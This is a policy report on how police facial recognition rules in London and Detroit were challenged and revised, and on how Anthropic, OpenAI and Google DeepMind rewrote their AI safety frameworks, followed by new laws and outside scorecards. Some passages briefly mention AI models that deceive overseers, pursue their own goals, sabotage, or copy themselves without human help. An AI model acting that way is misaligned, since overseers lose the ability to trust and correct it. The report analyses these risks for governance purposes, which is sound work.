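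Some lawyers think the court got the law wrong. The Administrative Court Blog's *In Accordance With Law* (2026) argues that earlier cases point against the judges' view that breadth alone can't make a power unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, focuses on the questions the narrow challenge left unanswered. For instance, the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

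### Detroit before and after the settlement

In Detroit, a settlement gave a court the power to enforce a policy whose enforcement, under Caceres, would have been left to the police. The department bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 its civilian overseers, the Board of Police Commissioners, approved one that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and barred arrests based on a match alone.

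In March 2019, before the board approved the policy, police used the software to search for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. It returned Robert Williams as a possible match, and detectives put his photo in a line-up of six. BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation, reports that the person who chose the photo had not been present at the theft and was relying on the security video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, several months after the policy was approved. The policy would have barred the original search, because shoplifting is neither a violent crime nor a home invasion, but nobody applied it to a case already in progress.

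Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is a better test of the 2019 policy, which had by then been in force for more than three years. Police held Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. The software had suggested her as a match, and the victim had then picked her photo from a line-up. As in New York, detectives could treat the line-up as the required corroboration.

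The June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit dealt with exactly this problem. Detroit agreed that its police would not:

- arrest anyone based solely on facial recognition results
- put someone in a line-up based solely on a match, without independent and reliable evidence linking them to the crime.

The department also had to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. The city paid Williams $300,000, and a federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the department couldn't withdraw the new rules on its own, and if detectives broke them, Williams's lawyers could take the city back to court without first having to prove a constitutional violation.

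Searches then became very rare. The table combines figures from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Neither gives a number for 2022.

| Year | Searches | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 115 | First full year of the 2019 policy |
| 2021 | 136 | |
| 2023 | 100 | Woodruff's arrest in February; she sues in August |
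| 2024 | 28 | Settlement in June; revised policy in August |
| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the settlement |

The department ran 91% fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023 and attributes the decline to the changes it made in August 2024. But the decline appears to have started earlier. At the 2023 pace of about eight searches a month, Detroit would have run 50 by the end of June 2024, when the settlement came. It ran 28 in the whole year, so even if all of them took place before July, the department was already searching 44% less often than in 2023.

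Woodruff's lawsuit may explain the early part of the fall. The suit attracted national attention, and that August the police chief, James White, announced tighter rules for line-ups that follow a face match. Negotiations with Williams's lawyers may also have made supervisors cautious before anyone signed. The settlement seems a better explanation for the further fall from 28 to 9, because by then detectives needed independent evidence before they could show a witness the match, and detectives who already have such evidence have less reason to run a search.

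Other explanations for the drop in searches are weaker. Detroit's homicides fell by about a fifth, from 252 in 2023 to 203 in 2024, while searches fell by 72%. The department had not simply lost its software either, since it stopped paying for facial recognition in 2022 but ran 100 searches in 2023.

Detectives could instead have moved their searches to another agency, as police did in several other cities. The Michigan State Police runs searches for Detroit under an agreement. Detroit's police department says its reports to the board include those searches, which would rule this explanation out. BridgeDetroit tried to check by asking the state police for their count, and received a bill for $1,000. It narrowed the request and was still waiting for an answer when it published its article.

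The 2019 policy, by contrast, had no visible effect on the number of searches, which rose in the policy's second year, but it may have influenced which crimes detectives ran searches for. In 2020, 107 of the 115 requests concerned aggravated assaults, robberies or murders, although at least one involved damage to property, which the policy doesn't obviously cover. So the department seems to have mostly kept to the limit on offences, which a supervisor could check from the request. The limit on arrests, which was harder to check, didn't protect Woodruff.

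Detroit's police get fewer results from the technology under the new rules. About 60% of the 2020 requests, or roughly 69, produced a possible match, while only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department still calls the technology useful. Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, wants to keep it for "the last resort". Ramis Wadood of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, praises the new policies but thinks the police should run no searches at all.

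The number of searches doesn't show how detectives handled the matches they got. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It confirmed it had completed the audit of past cases, but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings. Outsiders can't determine how often Detroit detectives arrested people without corroboration while the 2019 policy prohibited it, but the audit could show this if it is thorough.

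### Replacing police policies with a statute

The federal court's power over Detroit's agreement ends in 2028. A statute would last until a legislature repealed it, and the British government now wants such a law for England and Wales. It ran a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and responded on 4 November. Its proposals depend on the Police Reform Bill, and none is law yet.

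| Subject | In force now | Proposed for England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When police may scan faces | General police powers, human rights and data protection law, and each force's policy | A statute requiring use to be proportionate and based on intelligence |
| Detailed standards | Mostly police guidance and force policies, alongside a general code on surveillance cameras | A new statutory code of practice that all forces must follow |
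| Testing for bias | The general equality duty that South Wales Police breached | Rigorous independent testing |
| Oversight | Several bodies, including the data protection regulator whose audits are described earlier | One watchdog, which could ask a court to stop a force using the technology |

The proposed statute could be stricter than anything the courts have required. Bridges's lawyers argued that police should use live facial recognition only where they had reason to suspect that people they were looking for might be present, but the courts didn't think the law required this. The Home Office now says police will be able to use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". Depending on the final wording, this could restrict the Met's hotspot deployments, which require evidence of crime in an area but not of any particular person's presence. But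 with 10,000 names on a watchlist, someone on it could be present almost anywhere in London, so a loose version of the test would rule out very little.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan on 17 November but noted that the government hadn't said which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code of practice, how it would define necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. He also reported seeing differences in practice between forces at recent deployments. If Parliament leaves the important definitions to the forces, police will still write many of their own rules, and those differences will probably continue.

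Senior policing figures supported the proposals. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compared live facial recognition with fingerprints and DNA, and said it would catch many more criminals if there were legal safeguards and an officer made the final decision. The government points to a trial in Croydon, where cameras on street furniture led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but without a comparison area it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, or about 2,700 for each arrest, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

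Civil liberties groups want tighter limits. Statewatch, which monitors policing in Europe, argues in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* that the law should prohibit most uses. Big Brother Watch objected in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread across police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. It has urged the Met to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament acts.

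The Met is instead expanding its use of facial recognition. In June it planned to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November, 100 of its officers were testing handheld devices that scan people's faces on the street, according to a Big Brother Watch (2026) statement criticising the trial. The policy the High Court upheld covers a dedicated camera system, so the handheld devices need separate rules, which the Met will also write until the statute is in place.

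Scotland has no equivalent bill. Its government calls live facial recognition an operational matter for Police Scotland, the national force, which must still follow human rights and data protection law and a statutory code on biometrics. Webster, whose role doesn't extend to Scotland, said this left the country in a "perilous position" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*). He argued that without primary legislation, the force would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate. He also called the biometrics code "a poor substitute" and doubted that it was the right instrument for live scanning.

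Police Scotland said in September 2025 that it would continue working towards live facial recognition, after a public discussion about uses such as finding missing people and policing nightlife. The force would presumably have to undergo a review by its oversight body, the Scottish Police Authority, before deploying it. It also wants to try BriefCam, an AI system for searching recorded CCTV footage, on cameras in Aberdeen for three months. BriefCam can also recognise faces, but the force's proposal rules out using that function.

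## How AI companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Lawsuits pushed police in London and Detroit to rewrite their facial recognition policies. AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks often, without lawsuits pushing them to. Most of the old versions are still online, so anyone can compare them clause by clause.

Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. It overhauled the policy in October 2024 and again in February 2026. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one. Four clauses changed as follows:

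| Clause | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause commitment | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Escape clause | Only in an "extreme emergency" | When a rival is about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Competitors' conduct is part of the main rule |
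| Security against theft | Stricter at each level, with the higher levels still unwritten | Protection from states expected for the most capable models | Existing protection stays, and protection from states becomes advice to the industry |
| AI research threshold | None | Split in March 2025 into replacing a junior researcher and dramatically speeding up progress | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |

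### The promise to pause

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Later versions were more explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, but not necessarily to pause.

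The commitment also had an exception, which GovAI traced through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's own thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. An exception that might never have applied could now apply whenever a less careful rival kept up with Anthropic.

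Anthropic didn't advertise this change, though it revised perhaps the most important clause in the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes eleven notable changes for October 2024, but not the wider exception. In the same entry, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Its list of versions also includes no redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for that update.

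Anthropic removed the general promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. It still commits to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the AI research threshold. The table compares Anthropic's written duties before and after the change.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
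| Strong evidence that every rival at this level has strong safeguards | Delay until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Delay, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Delay | No clear duty to delay |

The first situation will probably be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty. That leaves the last two rows, where the new text is much weaker than the old one.

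Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must explain its reasoning, and when that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The new version therefore makes it harder for Anthropic to proceed unnoticed, but still leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

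### Security against insiders

The security clauses mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It didn't keep this promise. When it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy still said that details of ASL-4 would come in a future update. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

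Anthropic had dropped a closely related commitment on 31 March 2025, which was to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The policy's changelog records this and gives the reason that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. But the notice on Anthropic's update page called the new version a set of minor clarifications and didn't mention the dropped commitment, so anyone who read only that page would have missed it.

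On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to protect against. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from that range were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

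Anthropic announced the change and published a redline. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with a weapon, that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is plausible for weapons misuse by amateurs, although a single stolen copy could also reach many people if the thief published it.

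Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, gives a more practical explanation. Some people at Anthropic had understood ASL-3 to mean that even skilled employees with authorised access couldn't steal the weights, and he thought meeting that standard in the time available would have been unrealistic. The two explanations are compatible, but his suggests that the stricter reading would have forced Anthropic to delay the model or miss its own standard. Anthropic instead revised the standard openly, but by the test of timing described earlier, the limit on insiders failed.

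### Moving the AI research threshold

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI that speeds up AI research. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI research and demoted the earlier one to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

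By March 2025, Anthropic had two research thresholds. The lower one applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it crossed the higher threshold, and Anthropic would need, at a minimum, security against theft by states.

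On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. It had required less demanding safeguards than the higher threshold: ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and an affirmative case. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same ground as an affirmative case.

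The remaining threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. In April it clarified that this means progress in AI abilities overall, not the productivity of researchers. The policy illustrates the difference with a baseline year in which companies use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as powerful. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which would make training 81 times (9 × 9) as powerful.

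Suppose AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but did not affect the supply of chips. The total gain in one year would be 3 (from chips) × 9 (from algorithms) = 27 times, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. AI would have transformed the work of the company's researchers without crossing the threshold.

The July revision also excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. That makes sense if the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But crossing it also triggers an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report,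 so a narrower definition can postpone that review.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the old promises

In its February rewrite, Anthropic divided the policy into a list of things it will do whatever its competitors do and a list of things it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had. For instance, Anthropic promised to maintain ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy would have required security against theft by states for the most capable models, but Anthropic moved this to the industry list. It also moved the requirement for a strong argument that a highly capable model won't cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously.

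Anthropic's old policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and listed cyberattacks as a danger under assessment. The new one covers only chemical and biological weapons. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy for the removals, and guessed that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic added two kinds of document, one of which is a Risk Report published every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that the company uses only internally. Each report must describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's practice later differs from the description, the company must correct the practice or report the difference. Earlier publications had mostly described one model at its release, so they revealed less about systems that only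 employees could use.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for its safety work. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding more ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company keeps completed and changed goals in an archive, so readers can see if a target becomes easier.

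The goals aren't binding, however. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company can't achieve it. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but wouldn't stop a release. Anthropic also decides whether it has met each goal, which matters more when the goal is loosely worded than when it's measured by a count of successful attacks.

### The argument over the pause

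Anthropic's first argument for the change was that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models weren't dangerous enough to cross its higher thresholds, or that safeguards were nearly ready. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have forced Anthropic to halt development, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way to secure its weights against states sooner. He didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

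He also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else to act. Tests of its models might remain ambiguous for a long time, and until they became clear, governments and competitors could dismiss a pause as a false alarm. GovAI disagreed, arguing that because stopping is so expensive, a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and might have prompted others to cooperate.

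The claim that the old security requirements were impossible is partly right. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But the old policy's written minimum was ASL-4, which GovAI equates with the level below, SL4. Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum, and Karnofsky thought that even protection against ordinary state programmes could not be achieved within about two years without something close to a pause. The RAND report therefore shows only that meeting the requirement might have been very slow, not that it was impossible.

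Critics objected most strongly to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Some said its employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few concrete examples of this. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had included an exception for rivals, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI agreed that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

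The texts support the critics. Anthropic put the commitment in the first sentence of version 2.2 and the exception in a footnote, and it had widened that exception without listing that change among the notable ones. An attentive reader could have found the exception, but a company that wants people to understand a promise as conditional would normally state the condition next to it.

GovAI's overall verdict was mixed. It was rather negative at first, mainly because dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the extra risk from its models. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and it preferred an openly weaker policy to one that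 Anthropic wouldn't follow.

It also argued that Anthropic could have promised more without making its promises depend on competitors. For example, the company could have set minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Either step would have hurt its competitive position much less than a pause, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

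*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This gives some support to Karnofsky's point about incentives, since the company made the declaration after it no longer carried the old penalty. On the other side of the debate, the pause commitment ended less than nine months before it would probably have become relevant. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against states before training or releasing a model past the higher research threshold, unless it used the exception.

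### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI scored each from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing one only if every score was high or lower.

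The April 2025 version tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and some forms of autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. It dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It also removed the low and medium levels, which had never required special safeguards.

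The same version said OpenAI might relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition makes this exception stricter than Anthropic's 2024 one in one useful way, because it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

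OpenAI announced all these changes and gave reasons for them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed another change that OpenAI had not listed. The 2023 framework had called for tests on versions of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to reveal how dangerous the model could become. The new framework required such tests only if the company planned to release the model's weights. OpenAI rewrote the framework again in 2026, around the time its models were reaching the higher thresholds.

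Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. The first version, in May 2024, described levels of ability at which models could become dangerous and the kinds of protection that might then be needed. The second, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each ability level and added a section on models that might deceive their overseers. It also warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company justified this on security grounds, arguing that securing one company's model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is easy to steal elsewhere.

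The third version of Google's framework, released in September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate large numbers of people into harmful beliefs or actions. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google also extended safety reviews to some models that it uses internally on a large scale. By then, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did.

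### Which revisions were open

The table classifies the main changes by whether the company announced and explained them, and by whether they strengthened or weakened a limit.

| Company and date | Change | Notice | Kind | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals | Absent from the changelog, no redline | Quiet | Looser |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests | In the changelog but not the web notice | Partly open | Looser |
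| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed, exception for rivals added | Announced with reasons | Open | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fewer tests of fine-tuned models | Absent from the list of changes | Quiet | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Announced with reasons and a redline | Open | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation threshold added | Announced with reasons | Open | Tighter |
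| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause commitment removed | Announced with reasons, no redline | Open | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nuclear, radiological and cyber risks removed | No reason in the policy | Quiet | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Announced with reasons | Open | Tighter |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | Announced with reasons and a redline | Open | Looser |

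Most of the changes that companies didn't mention were in new versions they had announced. A company would describe several changes and leave out another. Such a summary can make the omission harder to spot, because readers who trust it have less reason to compare the texts.

Anthropic has published redlines, which mark the changes from the previous text, for version 2.2 and for every version after 3.0. It lists none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although these include its two biggest revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a table could have shown where each old commitment had gone.

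Companies can describe even small revisions inconsistently. When Anthropic redefined its research threshold in April 2026, it wrote on its update page that the edits didn't significantly change the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it also described the revision as mostly clarification, but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

Under its current rules, Anthropic must publish each new version of its safety framework by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object before a change applies. New York police, by contrast, considered public comments before finalising their facial recognition policy. Anthropic's board votes on changes in private, and any advice from the Trust is also private.

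### Laws about following the framework

Legislators have started to regulate the safety frameworks that companies once wrote entirely as they pleased. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework.

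In this report's terms, California has outlawed both drift and the quiet revision of important clauses. Open revision remains legal, so a company can still remove a promise to pause if it publishes the change and justifies it. The law therefore does most to stop companies from ignoring rules they still publish.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. The publicity from a lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

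New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish a framework, follow it, disclose changes to it and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could give New York more staff to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

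The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it, reassess it at least once a year and give it to the EU's AI Office. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

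The European regulator can therefore see more than the American public can. But the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. A company could therefore show the AI Office a revision without telling the public.

Anthropic covers its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the gravest risks and will address any legal requirements that differ elsewhere. The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic (2023) originally gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples.

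California's law covers nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks, so Anthropic still has legal duties concerning dangers that it removed from its own policy. But the duty to comply probably applies to its separate compliance document, not to everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that it can break with less legal risk. The ban on misleading statements may limit this, but the courts would have to decide how far it applies to a voluntary policy.

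### Where the texts and the practice diverge

Even when a clause stays the same, people can disagree about whether the company is applying it properly. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the danger from models that automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and helped develop the idea of these policies, reviewed that assessment with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

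A company can also be more cautious than its framework requires. After removing its general pause commitment, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and its alignment work, according to Lotz. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Someone who had read only the frameworks might have expected less restraint in 2026 than in 2025, when the commitment was still in force.

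Some of Anthropic's newest limits aren't in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the November essay that disclosed the delay, Amodei announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He hopes to formalise the company's new voluntary measures over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop them without the board vote and changelog entry that it requires for changes to the policy.

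## Outside scoring and companies' own reports of lapses

Several groups have scored AI companies on their promises and on how well they keep them, mostly using what the companies publish. Companies have also begun to admit some of their lapses, including a gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards that lasted about 11 months.

### Scoring the promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and label AI-generated images. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept these commitments.

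In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and awarded a point for each question if this material showed that the company had done what the question described. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

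The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

One of the questions on weights was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee trying to steal a model. The answers show how the scoring worked:

- Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that such a programme existed.
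- OpenAI got no point because the scorers found no evidence of a programme.
- Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but got no point because it didn't clearly say that it used this to protect its own AI systems.
- Palantir, a data analysis company, got the point by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models.

Anthropic therefore earned its point with a passage in a document it wrote itself. OpenAI may have had a better programme and not disclosed it, since describing such defences in detail can help a thief. A yes-or-no question also wouldn't detect a change like the one Anthropic made in May 2025, when it excluded more kinds of insiders from its security standard, because the company would keep its point as long as it had any programme.

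Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a promise without publishing proof, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. They scored disclosure anyway because they think companies that make public promises should show how they keep them. That standard is reasonable, but the scores reflect a company's conduct only as far as the company discloses it.

The default points also affect the averages. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, but its detailed results give 23%, with 10 companies at zero instead of 11. The difference comes from Palantir, which counts as zero in the lower figure but gets full marks in the higher one, adding about 6 points to the average (100 ÷ 16). The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but half of them got full marks because their main models produced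 neither.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company points on two questions about sharing information, but these add at most 6.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap.

Other writers have read these scores as a record of what companies did. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), apparently citing this study, reported that companies had "inconsistently fulfilled" their voluntary commitments and had shown the least commitment to protecting weights. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that companies had published very little evidence about how they protect weights.

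### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a subject it doesn't mention and 100% for one it covers to the highest possible standard. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

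Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Most companies could still improve a lot without inventing anything, since a company that copied the best version of each clause from its competitors would score 54%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so in the earlier model's terms, their limits have imprecise triggers.

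A company can get a good score for its framework without following it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August, and its score of 16% is based only on that version.

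SaferAI had a conflict of interest in scoring G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, because it had helped to write G42's framework. It disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul promises

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

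The overall grade combines the quality of a company's promises with evidence of its behaviour, such as its models' results on safety tests and its response to serious incidents. One indicator is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

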